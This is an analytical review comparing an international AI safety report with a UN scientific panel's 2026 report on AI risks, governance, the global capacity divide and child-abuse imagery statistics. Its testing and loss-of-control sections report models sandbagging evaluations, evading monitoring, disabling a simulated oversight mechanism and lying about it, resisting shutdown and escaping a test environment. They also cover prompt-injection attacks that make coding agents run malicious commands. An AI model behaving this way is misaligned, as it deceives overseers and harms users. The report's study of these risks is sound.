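Other scores have risen so quickly that they are hard to forecast. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems, some at research level, written by professional mathematicians. Bengio and colleagues reported a score of about 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5, and quoted experts who saw an even chance that models would reach 75% on the undergraduate-level problems by 2030. Five months later the Panel reported a score of 88%, on a set that also includes harder problems. The Panel also found that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose models, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

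The Safety Report said most experts agreed that AI could not solve mathematical problems that require new insight. That judgement is now as outdated as the scores. About a quarter of the FrontierMath problems are research-level questions, so a model can't reach 88% without solving many of them.

Bengio and colleagues present four OECD scenarios for AI progress to 2030, in which it stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and call all four plausible. The first assumes that capabilities stay roughly where they were in 2025, which the results of 2026 contradict. Progress could still slow or stop later for lack of energy, data or investment. It would accelerate only if AI sped up the research that produces better AI.

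### The Panel's seven domains

At the launch of the *Preliminary Report*, Guterres said that the Panel was there to assess AI's real impacts "across economies and societies" (United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026)). Its members therefore cover far more ground than the writers of the Safety Report. Their findings fall into seven domains, each shown here with one example:

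- **AI science, advances and trajectories.** An index that combines about 40 benchmarks has risen by 15.3 points a year since April 2024, compared with 8.1 points a year before.
- **Science, health, education and agriculture.** In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved results in mathematics practice by 48%, but the students who had relied on it did worse when tested later. A version that gave hints improved practice by 127% and reduced the later harm.
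- **Economic implications.** Productivity gains in single tasks do not automatically add up to gains for a whole economy.
- **Security, systems and the environment.** A model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.
- **Human rights, information and democracy.** Further training made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and false claims persuaded people as well as true ones did.
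- **Culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety.** At least 24% of adults in the United States use chatbots for therapy or companionship.
- **Management, governance and reliability.** Governments, companies and other bodies use more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary pledges.

The Panel's members find that AI benefits schools, clinics and farms that have the skills and institutions to use it well. They base their warning about control mainly on an argument about measurement.

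### Why testing falls behind

Frontier developers mostly test their own models, whereas companies that make medicines or aircraft have to satisfy independent assessors. The law requires some disclosures, but the Panel concludes that assurance "largely depends on developer goodwill". Leading developers have begun to restrict models that cross certain risk thresholds, but they define the thresholds themselves, and there is no standard outside check on whether a model has crossed one.

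An outside tester would also have trouble, because benchmarks become less useful over time. If the questions and answers are on the internet, they may end up in a model's training data, and the model can then reproduce an answer without being able to solve a similar problem, so test designers increasingly keep their questions private. A benchmark can also become too easy. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, the best models now answer about 95% of the questions correctly, up from 36% in 2023. At that level, the test can't distinguish a very capable model from an even better one.

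This is only a nuisance for a customer choosing an assistant, but it matters more for dangerous skills. Bengio and colleagues show that the best models approach or exceed experts' scores on a range of tests relevant to biological and chemical weapons. A few years ago, developers could cite a low score on such a test as a simple reason to think a model was safe. Now they have to show that their safeguards work or that the remaining practical obstacles are high enough.

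Models can also increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. In one experiment, researchers gave OpenAI's o3 questions from a test of dangerous capabilities and told it that a high score might lead to some of its abilities being removed. Its written reasoning included the possibility that the exercise was a test of whether it would sabotage itself. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual when told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use.

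Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar when their software recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution until the test ended. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to do this, but a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

Evaluation awareness makes good safety results much less informative. If a model refuses to help a tester plan an attack, the tester can't be sure that it would also refuse a real criminal, because it may have recognised the test. Developers depend mostly on results like this to show that their models are safe. Bad results remain informative, since a model that helps plan the attack has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test.

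The Panel describes several ways to improve testing. Testers can read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but this helps only if the text reflects what actually produced the answer. Training can make this method less reliable. Bengio and colleagues warn that when developers penalise a model for misbehaviour they spot, it may learn to produce outputs that evade monitoring. Testers can also train a classifier, a simpler program that looks for signs of dishonesty in the model's internal activity. An independent tester needs the developer's permission to do this with a closed model.

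Companies and regulators can also keep monitoring a model after its release, through incident reports and anonymised usage records. But developers have no common standard for sharing such records, and nobody can collect them for open-weight models.

### Agents and loss of control

AI agents are harder to oversee than chatbots because a person can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, while an agent may act on a bad decision, such as deleting files, before anyone reads its explanation. They are also harder to test, because testers have to follow them through tasks that may last for hours. Agents that work together can come into conflict or collude in ways that no test of a single agent would reveal.

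The Panel's most quoted figure on agents is that attackers could trick widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. It comes from a 2025 study by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, who hid instructions in material that such agents read, such as documentation. For example, a programmer might ask an agent to install free software whose manual contains a hidden instruction to send the programmer's passwords to a stranger. The agent's model receives both the request and the manual as text, and cannot reliably distinguish which parts are instructions it should follow.

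The 84% figure is the highest success rate in a set of deliberate attacks, not the share of coding agents that criminals have hijacked. A newer agent may resist such attacks better or worse. The figure also measures a different danger from an AI system escaping all human control. A hijacked agent follows an attacker's instructions instead of its user's, and it can still harm a company by exposing its passwords.

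The usual safeguard is to have a human approve what the agent does, but the Panel cautions that a reviewer at the end of the process, or even at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome. Someone who has to approve two hundred harmless commands a day will probably approve the next one without reading it. The Panel would rather assign people to cases that involve high uncertainty or ethical judgement. It also finds that nobody has yet turned "human oversight" into a requirement that an inspector could measure, for example by checking whether a person could stop the agent in time and undo what it had done.

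Developers also use agents to build the next generation of models, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress. The Panel reports that AI generates 75% of AI developers' new code, a figure it takes from a post by Google's chief executive. But research involves more than writing code. On an AI research benchmark, agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often on eight-hour ones.

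Bengio and colleagues found mixed evidence for such a speed-up. Researchers often work towards ambiguous goals, and it can take them a long time to learn whether a change has improved a model. In a pilot study, experts in AI forecasting saw a 20% chance that six years of progress would soon happen in two, while skilled general forecasters put the chance at 8%.

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control more narrowly than newspapers tend to. One or more AI systems would have to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it would have to be impossible or extremely costly. This would take three things together:

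- **Capability.** The system must be able to undermine control. In laboratory tests, models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it.
- **Propensity.** The system must tend to use that ability harmfully. Training can produce goals that nobody chose. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.
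- **Opportunity.** People must deploy the system where it can do serious damage. An agent with access to cloud computing could copy itself to other machines, while a customer service chatbot normally could not.

People still decide the third of these directly, by choosing which permissions to grant, so governments could act on it soonest. But companies that restrict their agents may lose customers to rivals that don't.

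In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems were not capable enough to cause a loss of control. Models that misbehaved in laboratories mostly failed in basic ways or were caught. The Panel sounded more alarmed in July, warning that the risk grows significantly as people give systems more agency and that existing oversight cannot adequately manage it. The Panel did not estimate the probability of a loss of control, and its examples of models resisting shutdown also came from laboratories. OpenAI's agents have since escaped their test environment, which makes the warning harder to dismiss.

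Even so, the measurement argument shows only that nobody can currently give strong assurance that a highly autonomous system will stay under control. It does not establish how likely such a system is to get out of control, and experts disagree about that as much as ever.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI capabilities change quickly, while good evidence about their effects takes time to collect. A government that acts early may lock in an ineffective or harmful rule, but if it waits for conclusive evidence, harm may occur before it acts.

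The US government's experience shows a drawback of acting early. In 2023 it ordered companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, more than any developer was known to have used. It later revoked the order. Computing power served as a stand-in for danger, but developers keep learning to get more out of the same amount. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that this efficiency improves about threefold a year, though the figure could be anywhere from twofold to sixfold. At threefold, a developer could match today's performance in four years with about an eightieth of the computing power. A fixed threshold would therefore miss increasingly capable models over time.

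Waiting is also risky. Based on evidence up to late 2025, a government could reasonably have put off planning for cyberattacks by AI acting without human help, because nobody had reported one. Only a few months later, models were finding decades-old flaws in major operating systems on their own.

A partial solution is to decide in advance what to do if a warning sign appears. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have such policies. In 2025 each added safeguards against biological or chemical misuse to a new model after tests had raised an early warning or failed to rule out the danger, even though there was no proof that the model was dangerous. A government could write similar conditions into law, but it would need its own way of knowing when they had been met, which raises the problem of testing again.

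The Panel adopts the idea of the dilemma but puts more emphasis on the danger of waiting, warning that it may be too late to intervene by the time the evidence exists. It is less pessimistic about the way forward and calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable".

### Where the two reports agree, and what the Panel adds

Both papers find that AI's abilities are uneven but growing quickly, and that test scores are a poor guide to how a system will behave in use. They also find that no known method reliably keeps a highly autonomous system under control. Neither recommends specific policies.

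This agreement would be stronger confirmation if the two groups were wholly separate. Bengio helps lead both, and at least three other members of the Panel advised on the Safety Report. The Panel also cites the Safety Report for some of its central claims, including the evidence dilemma and the reliance on developers' goodwill. However, the Panel's 40 members come from every region and include specialists in children's rights, languages and journalism. They broadly endorsed the argument about control, although they had little professional reason to favour it.

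The Panel had several more months of evidence, and it gives far more space to AI's benefits and to subjects outside the Safety Report's scope. Its most important addition is that most governments, including those of many rich countries, lack the technical staff to assess a frontier model. Better tests would therefore help only the few states that could run them, unless others acquired the means or could rely on a shared institution.

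### What the Panel cannot yet say

The Panel lists several subjects on which it can't draw confident conclusions. One is biological and chemical misuse by non-state actors. The Panel finds that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed for such misuse, but it can't say how large the danger is or under what conditions it could lead to a deliberately caused pandemic. Bengio and colleagues had reached roughly the same conclusion five months earlier.

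The gap in evidence on governance instruments is more awkward for an advisory body. The Panel counted about 40 types of instrument, but few come with any measure of their real-world effect. For some, the only measures are of inputs, such as money spent or staff trained. The report does not establish, for example, whether incident reporting works better than licensing. The Panel can tell governments that existing safeguards are too weak, but it does not yet have the evidence to say which new ones would be stronger.

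The Panel also has little evidence on how private conversations with chatbots collectively affect society. Researchers can count the hours that people spend with a companion app and document the worst cases, but they can't yet show whether this use lowers trust or voter turnout. There are no standard measurements of the energy, water and minerals that an AI system uses over its whole life, so companies' figures are hard to compare. The Panel is similarly unsure about AI's effects on jobs and economic growth.

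Some of these gaps may narrow soon. The Panel plans briefs on child safety, the environment and whether governance instruments work, and the United Nations (2026) expects its first comprehensive report in 2027.

The exclusion of military AI from the Panel's mandate will last longer. The *Preliminary Report* therefore leaves out autonomous weapons, where a loss of control could kill people immediately. The exclusion also covers biological and chemical risks that involve the military domain. For example, the Panel could study a terrorist group's use of a model to design a pathogen, but not an army laboratory's use of the same model for the same purpose.

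## The development view: the risk of being left out

The Panel found that most governments cannot test a frontier model. Many also have no AI data centre on their territory, few engineers who could adapt a model, and little influence over the rules. ITU, UNCTAD and many governments of the global South see this as the main danger. They fear that their clinics, schools and firms will either go without AI or come to depend on systems that foreign companies control.

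### The case for putting exclusion first

The argument starts with people who miss out on a benefit. The Panel reports that AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, and that thousands kept their sight because a network of clinics could treat them. In a country without the software or the clinics, similar patients go blind. Nobody records this as a harm from AI, since no AI was involved, but the patients are no better off than if a faulty program had missed their disease.

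The gap may also widen by itself. Developers increasingly need access to frontier models to produce the next generation, so those who are ahead are more likely to stay ahead. Tech Policy Press' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Should Tackle the AI Language Gap* similarly argues that companies compete to build models for a few dominant languages, whose speakers then get more out of AI year after year.

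Investment follows the same pattern. The Panel puts the projected 2026 capital spending of the largest American cloud companies at about 770 billion dollars, around three times what the rest of the world spends. António Guterres told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that many developing countries receive "just a trickle" of private AI investment, according to Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026). He also said that a third of humanity is offline. ITU's figure of 2.2 billion people is closer to a quarter, but those people cannot use even a free chatbot.

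Depending on foreign AI also carries risks. A supplier with few competitors can charge high prices, and a foreign government could threaten to cut off computing power. If AI moves income from workers to the owners of a few companies abroad, countries that rely on taxing wages will lose revenue.

A country without much AI gives up most of the benefits and avoids only some of the risks. A hospital with no chatbot avoids a chatbot's mistakes, for example, but fraudsters and hackers can use AI against people who have never used it themselves. The Panel finds the global South especially vulnerable to misuse because it has fewer means of limiting the damage.

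In a 2025 speech, ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin said that "we cannot expect countries to implement safeguards they had no role in designing". She was referring to safeguards that don't fit local conditions. Even a government that cares only about safety therefore has a reason to want more countries involved in designing safeguards.

### Access and capacity

Access to AI is spreading fairly quickly. More than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 came from middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam, according to World Bank research summarised in eTrade for all's *Strengthening AI Foundations*. A student in Jakarta can use much the same model as one in San Francisco. But Indonesia has almost no say in what data the developer trains the model on, which requests it refuses, how well it handles Indonesian, or what happens if the company withdraws the service.

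The Panel calls this second thing "capacity" and divides it into infrastructure, talent, and the ability to govern AI and use it in public services. The figures below, from the Panel and the World Bank, show that few countries and companies hold the main inputs.

| Input | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, 2025 | United States 75%, China 15%, all other countries 10% |
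| Notable AI models, 2025 | Private firms produced 91% |
| Advanced chips | One company has 80% or more of the market at each of three steps: ASML in lithography machines, TSMC in production, Nvidia in design |
| Capacity of data centres that rent space to several customers, June 2025 | High-income countries 77%, low-income countries less than 0.1% |
| Cloud computing exports | United States about 87% |

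The first row covers only clusters that researchers know about, and it shows where the machines are, which may differ from where their users are. A firm in Nairobi, for example, can rent computing power in Virginia. The World Bank therefore advises governments to weigh the costs before they promote domestic data centres. For a small country with an unreliable electricity supply, renting may well be the better choice.

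Building data centres at home doesn't guarantee control over them either. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examines 775 data centre projects outside the United States and estimates that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment value. Those companies may have to obey American law wherever their machines are. This is a first estimate based on public data, but it suggests that governments should ask who will run a new data centre.

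The 91% figure shows a second divide, between companies and governments. Even a rich country may have little influence over what private firms decide about safeguards and releases.

Developing countries also have little part in writing the rules. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* warns that they have a large stake in AI's future but little influence over its direction, and that global governance may fail as a result. UNCTAD counts 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in major discussions of AI governance. The UN Secretary-General's advisory body gave the same number in 2024 for countries that belonged to none of seven prominent initiatives outside the UN, such as those of the G7 and the OECD.

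The count is therefore older than the Dialogue, at which every UN member state could speak. UNCTAD's other well-known finding, that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, is also becoming dated. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the adoption of such strategies has particular momentum among lower-income economies, while advanced models and large-scale computing remain in a few countries. More governments now have a strategy and a chance to speak, but they haven't gained much of what the table lists.

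eTrade for all's *AI's $4.8 trillion future* summarises four remedies that UNCTAD proposes. Companies would publicly disclose information about their AI, much as many now report on their environmental and social record. Countries would share a global facility that gives them all access to AI infrastructure. Open data and open-source software would spread knowledge, and governments would help one another acquire skills. The shared facility is the most ambitious remedy. It would still have to buy chips from the same few suppliers, but as one large customer it could bargain for better terms than many small ones could.

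### How exclusion becomes a safety problem

People speak more than 7,000 languages, but AI developers build and test for only a small fraction of them. The Panel cites an estimate that over 1,000 languages now have the social, digital and data foundations needed to include them meaningfully in AI systems. The main obstacle for those languages is a lack of investment.

Poor performance in a language can be dangerous as well as unfair. The Panel finds that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. A model learns to refuse harmful requests partly from examples, and if nearly all of these are in English, it may not refuse the same requests in other languages. This affects people everywhere, because someone in London who wants dangerous instructions can translate the request into one of those languages.

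Errors in ordinary use can do as much damage. The Panel's examples include medical mistranslations in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. If a clinic used a model to translate a prescription and "every two days" came out as "twice a day", the patient would take four times the dose. A doctor who doesn't read Tigrinya couldn't catch the error, and the patient would have no reason to suspect one because the sentence reads well. The developer may never learn of it if nobody on its staff speaks the language.

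Researchers are also less likely to find such harms. According to the Panel, most evidence on AI's effects and most methods for evaluating models come from rich, English-speaking settings. A lack of documented accidents when people use AI in Tigrinya, for example, would be very weak evidence that few have happened.

Local developers could fix some of this by training an open-weight model further on their own language. But further training can weaken a model's safeguards, even by accident. The Panel suggests national or regional AI safety institutes and placements for regulators' technical staff, which would help countries notice when safeguards have been weakened. An institute needs people who know both the language and the technology, though, and foreign companies try to hire the same people.

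### ITU's report, theme by theme

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* covers many of the same topics, but ITU states in a disclaimer that the opinions and findings do not necessarily reflect its views or those of its members. Part I is a white paper by Robert Trager's team at the University of Oxford, and ITU credits Sumaya Nur Adan with leading the drafting. Part II recounts what speakers said at the AI Governance Dialogue in July 2025. The best guides to ITU's own views are Bogdan-Martin's foreword and speech, in which she asks for inclusion, capacity and technical standards.

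On AI agents, one of the white paper's six themes, Adan and her co-authors call for visibility, liability and inclusivity. Agents would carry identifiers and keep logs that nobody could secretly alter, and companies that kept such records might face lower penalties when something went wrong. Governments of the global South, workers and civil society groups would help decide what the logs record, who may read them and when agents may operate. The idea is attractive, but the paper doesn't explain how a government would enforce it against a company with no office in its country. The chapter's performance figures, now out of date, show that in early 2025 the best agent fixed just over half of a set of real software bugs, but almost none that would take a programmer an hour.

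The chapter on labour reports that generative AI has reduced both job postings and earnings for freelance writers, translators and designers on online platforms. Highly rated freelancers may have lost the most. In customer service, AI helped workers solve 15% more problems per hour on average, with most of the gain going to less experienced staff. The chapter also describes factory and clerical workers as especially vulnerable, but it cites a 2019 paper, written before chatbots could do much office work. Poorer countries have a smaller share of jobs exposed to AI, but the losses on freelance platforms could hurt workers there who use these sites to earn money from abroad.

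Only 32 countries host the kind of data centre that advanced AI development requires, and more than 150 have none, according to an Oxford study of June 2025 cited in ITU's report. American and Chinese companies operate over 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. Without chips, cloud services and good data, many countries might become "passive consumers of AI", as Part II puts it.

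Speakers at the meeting pointed to obstacles that new data centres wouldn't remove. Lacina Koné, who heads the Smart Africa alliance, said many people live within reach of a network but can't afford a device or find anything useful in their language. Costa Rica's vice minister for technology reported that connectivity there stands at 85%, but far fewer people use AI.

Electricity is another obstacle. Adan and her co-authors calculate that someone who sends a chatbot 100 messages a day uses only about 10 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly the energy of five hot showers. But the world's AI data centres may need 327 gigawatts by 2030. Munga (2026) points out in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?* that only 53% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa have electricity.

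The white paper concedes that few firms adopt formal standards from bodies such as ITU, because industry's unofficial frameworks come out sooner. One remedy it offers is ITU's "focus groups", which do preparatory work before formal work on a standard begins. ITU has since started two more, one on robots and other embodied AI and one on verifying the identity of AI agents. Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that China has understood the value of this work better than most. A Chinese state-backed academy leads the effort to turn ITU's 2025 standard for benchmarking large models into a testing system. Small countries can also join technical committees, but a ministry with only a few engineers can't send them to every meeting.

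The two remaining themes are safety and international coordination. The Oxford researchers classify risks in much the same way as the Safety Report and find few tools that deal with real incidents on a large scale. They put some hope in verification, which means checking another party's claims about things like its computing power and safety measures, as inspectors do in arms control. They find coordination fragmented, with a few countries setting the agenda and over 100 lacking a meaningful voice. Bogdan-Martin of ITU used the same figure in her speech.

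ITU does not appear to have published a 2026 edition by early December 2026, despite the word "annual" in the title. It did publish other work on AI that year, including an *AI for Good Innovate for Impact Interim Report 2026* and a framework for measuring how ready a country is to adopt AI.

### The Ten Pillars

The ten points that Al Mesmar and Bouverot drew from the July 2025 meeting are broad enough for most governments to accept:

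1. **Practice:** move from declarations to rules and tools that people can apply and adapt.
2. **Participation:** let governments, companies, civil society, academics and technical experts make policy together, with a seat for every country.
3. **Transparency:** make it possible to understand how developers build and test AI systems and how people use them.
4. **Inclusion:** give people a part in shaping AI and its rules, as well as access to it.
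5. **Capacity:** provide advice, training, stronger institutions and financial support.
6. **Environment:** plan for AI's use of energy and water, and promote efficient data centres and renewable power.
7. **Sectors:** involve the people concerned in fields such as health, farming and disaster relief.
8. **Standards:** develop benchmarks and audit methods through international bodies.
9. **Computing power and models:** widen access to computing power, and hold powerful systems to risk assessments and accountability rules.
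10. **Compatibility:** make national policies fit together and keep them adaptable.

The second, fourth and fifth pillars deal directly with exclusion. Human rights and loss of control, the main concerns of OHCHR and the Safety Report, do not appear by name in any of the ten. The co-chairs also do not say who should pay for the fifth pillar or by when. The ninth combines two aims that may conflict, because it becomes harder to check what people do with a capable model as more of them have the computing power to train or adapt one.

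### Does the UN's remedy make the problem worse?

Bradley McNeil, a doctoral researcher at McMaster University in Canada, thinks the UN's plans may deepen the dependence they are supposed to reduce. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, notes that the Panel warns of power concentrated in a few companies while it promotes the spread of AI to poorer countries. Spreading AI takes money, chips and expertise, and the same companies have most of these. A country might get a local firm to build its data centre and still run it on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud software and OpenAI's models. It would then have more AI but would also become another customer of these companies.

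McNeil argues that spreading AI and reducing concentration are different goals, and that the UN has mostly pursued the first. It treats a country's absence from the AI economy as the problem and participation as the solution. He would like the UN to also consider who controls the infrastructure.

Some of his criticism of the Panel is mistaken. He presents a global AI fund as the Panel's proposed response, but the fund is the Secretary-General's idea, and the Panel says only that it "may help". He also faults the Panel for not recommending reforms, but its mandate doesn't allow it to do so. His central point still holds. Recipients of donated computing time depend on the donor if the donor can end it, and a fund that runs on such gifts would leave the donors in control.

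McNeil faces a harder question about what a poor country should do in the meantime. African governments have themselves asked for investment. Their 2025 declaration on AI proposed a $60 billion fund, which had yet to get under way by July 2026, according to Munga. Africa has less than 1% of the world's data centre capacity, and only 5% of its AI specialists can get the computing power they need. If governments there refuse foreign companies' money, they will stay independent of those companies but may have very little AI.

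### The AI for Good Global Commission

The AI for Good Global Commission, which ITU launched in July 2026, is a good test of McNeil's charge, although he doesn't mention it. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, co-chair the commission, which has more than 40 members. The corporate members include Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Amazon's Andy Jassy, Microsoft's Brad Smith and Anthropic's Jack Clark, according to Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026). Three of the four companies in McNeil's example of a dependent data centre are therefore represented on the commission.

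According to the AI for Good Global Commission's *Strategic Overview*, the members will examine how the concentration of computing power and data affects AI's development. The members include executives who profit from that concentration. They know the subject well, but they have a reason to prefer remedies that sell more chips and cloud services.

At its launch the Commission had no members from civil society or universities who might argue the other way. More than 45 organisations and experts complained about this in ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026). They asked for independent seats and an explanation of how the Commission relates to the Panel and the Dialogue. One signatory, the child safety researcher Sonia Livingstone, is a member of the Panel. An early version of the AI for Good Global Commission's *About the Commission* page listed civil society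 among the groups the Commission brings together. A later version omits civil society and states that new commissioners will join and broaden the range of perspectives. ITU may yet give some of those seats to the critics, as the second of the Ten Pillars would suggest.

ITU argues that the Commission is useful because it connects the people who can build things with the countries that need them. The Commission aims to promote trust in AI, close gaps in infrastructure and skills, and apply AI to global problems. Stokel-Walker reports that the governments of the United States and China are absent, and that ITU's deputy head, Tomas Lamanauskas, considers binding global rules out of reach in the present political climate. If he is right, voluntary promises from companies may be the most that ITU can get. ITU has had some success with such promises. At the same July gathering, its *AI for Good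 and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) announced that a separate ITU coalition for connecting people to the internet had passed its target of 100 billion dollars.

Munga, a former adviser to Kenya's government, sees an opening for Africa, which has the largest group of policymakers on the Commission. Kagame, the digital ministers of Namibia, Nigeria and Togo, and a commissioner of the African Union could agree on priorities and press the companies to finance them.

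She is also wary because ITU modelled the new body on its Broadband Commission. In 15 years, that commission issued more than 70 policy recommendations and helped start a project that connects schools to the internet, yet only 36% of people in Africa use the internet today. Far more people are connected than in 2010, but it is hard to say how much the commission contributed, since it could only advise.

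McNeil's charge rests on who the new commissioners are, because so far they have held one meeting, at which they called for urgent action on trust and access. The contracts that follow will be better evidence. McNeil will have been right if a data centre in Lagos can run only one American company's software, with that company's staff in charge, but the country will have gained some control as well as the machines if the centre's Nigerian operators can switch to another model or cloud provider and keep their data.

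## Which harms should come first

A government with ten AI specialists could assign them to combat fake nude images of schoolgirls, test AI agents that might slip out of control, or bring AI to rural clinics. The institutions that assess these problems mostly agree on the facts about all three but disagree about which should come first. Child protection agencies start with people AI has already harmed, many AI scientists start with disasters that have yet to happen, and development agencies start with countries that have little AI.

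### What each document puts first

Few of the documents contain an explicit ranking, so the ranking in the table is inferred from their scope, the order of their contents and their recommendations.

| Document | What comes first | On what ground |
|---|---|---|
| B-Tech's taxonomy (May 2024) | No right ranks above another, and companies start with the most severe harms | How gravely people suffer, how many, and whether anyone can repair it |
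| UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report* (April 2025) | Developing countries' lack of AI and of influence over it | A few countries and firms hold the technology and write the rules |
| Safety Report (February 2026) | Risks at the frontier, from fraud to loss of control | Capabilities grow faster than the means to test and control them |
| The Panel's *Preliminary Report* (July 2026) | AI-made child abuse imagery and sexual deepfakes, then chatbots' effects on mental health | These harms have already happened |
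| Türk's speech and open letter (September 2026) | Existential risk from advanced AI | Models already show signs of evading control |
| The Panel's brief on agents (September 2026) | Loss of control | The incident at OpenAI |

A single incident changed what the Panel worked on first. In July, its members put loss of control near the end of their list of risks and planned briefs on subjects such as the environment and child safety. OpenAI's agents then broke out, so the Panel published its first brief on agents instead.

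The order of paragraphs in a report is weak evidence of its priorities. The Panel says it covers "some of the most pressing" risks but does not explain how it chose them, and critics have faulted it for this. It describes present harms first and then, "looking ahead", what might follow. A writer can sensibly use that order without thinking present harms are more important.

### The consultation before the Dialogue

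The UN held six months of consultations before the Dialogue and received more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups ranked safety first, and transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

Governments can put capacity first and still care about safety. Most UN members are developing countries with no frontier developer on their territory, so they can do little about a dangerous model except ask others to deal with it. But they can use training, money and computing power immediately, and the UN is a natural place to ask for them. Capacity also includes the ability to test AI, so a ministry that wants its own testers could reasonably have put either answer first.

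"Safety" is also ambiguous. A children's charity worried about companion chatbots and a laboratory worried about agents resisting shutdown would both rank it first but spend the money on different things. So although the results show a gap between governments and everyone else, they don't show whether recorded harms or possible catastrophes should come first. The people who sent submissions also chose to do so, and may not be typical of their groups.

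Governments also disagree with each other. At the Dialogue, the American official spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth, while the European Union's representative warned of a race to the bottom. Governments agree more easily about protecting children. According to Tanner and colleagues, the G7 leaders called in June for age-appropriate chatbots and joint measures against AI-generated abuse imagery. Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge at the Dialogue a few weeks later. Agreement is probably easier here because nobody blames the victims and no government gains from the harm.

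### Abuse imagery: the survey

The Panel reports that 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images manipulated into sexualised deepfakes. The figure is an estimate from household surveys by UNICEF, Interpol and ECPAT, a network that campaigns against child sexual exploitation. According to UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026), interviewers questioned about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each country. Researchers then scaled up the share who reported a deepfake in the past year, using population data and estimates of how many children go online.

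UNICEF Innocenti's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026) reported results for nine of the countries in September. Interviewers asked the children how often this had happened to them in the past year: "Someone used Artificial Intelligence to create fake sexual images or videos of me." Any answer other than "never" counted as a yes. The total for the nine countries was 1,114,012, but this figure is far less precise than it looks.

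Brazil accounts for about 500,000 of these children, because 3% of the children surveyed there said yes, or about 30 in a sample of 1,000. With so few, the true number could easily be a third higher or lower through sampling error alone. Brazil, Pakistan and Mexico together make up 86% of the total, so the total depends heavily on the answers of several dozen children.

Children's answers could make the estimate too low or too high. UNICEF Innocenti points out that children may not know about images of themselves, which would make it too low, and some will not tell an interviewer about an experience that shames them. It could be too high because a child who sees her face on someone else's body usually can't tell whether the sender used AI or an ordinary photo editor. A young woman in Montenegro described being sent such an image from a fake profile during a school break. The image would have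 hurt her as much either way, but how it was made affects how much of the harm to attribute to AI.

The Panel adds two details that the survey doesn't support. It places the 11 countries in the global South, but they come from a list of 12 in Safe Online's *Disrupting Harm* that includes Armenia, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia. This hardly affects the total, since those four contribute less than 1% of the nine-country figure. More importantly, the Panel writes that the numbers are "increasing alarmingly", but UNICEF and its partners added the question about AI only in the second round of surveys, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

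Even so, the survey gives good reason to think the harm is common. The same children also said whether anyone had shared sexual images of them without permission. UNICEF's figures for the nine countries add up to about 800,000 children who reported this, fewer than reported AI fakes. Most of the difference comes from Pakistan, where ten times as many children reported a fake as reported a shared image. Some may have found it easier to call a real picture fake. But if the comparison is even roughly right, a form of abuse that barely existed a few years ago is already about as common as a much older one.

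### Abuse imagery: the hotline

The Panel's other figure, more than 8,000 AI-made abuse images and videos in 2025, comes from the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026). The foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet, relied mainly on its own analysts' findings. According to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026), the images came from user reports, and analysts labelled an image as AI-made if, for example, it contained obvious mistakes or the victim said it was.

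The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* reports 8,029 AI-made images and videos of child sexual abuse, 14% more than in 2024. The Panel describes such material as "increasing exponentially", which is hard to reconcile with a 14% rise. The number of videos did rise much faster, from 13 to 3,443, according to Fortune's *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM*. If both counts use the same definitions, the number of still images must have fallen by about a third.

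The one-third fall in still images counted in 2025 probably reflects what people reported and what analysts recognised, rather than an equal fall in the number offenders made. As image generators improve, they make fewer obvious mistakes, so analysts may file more of their output as photographs of real abuse. The count could then fall while the problem grew. It also doesn't show how many children are affected, because one offender can make hundreds of images of the same child, or images of a child who doesn't exist.

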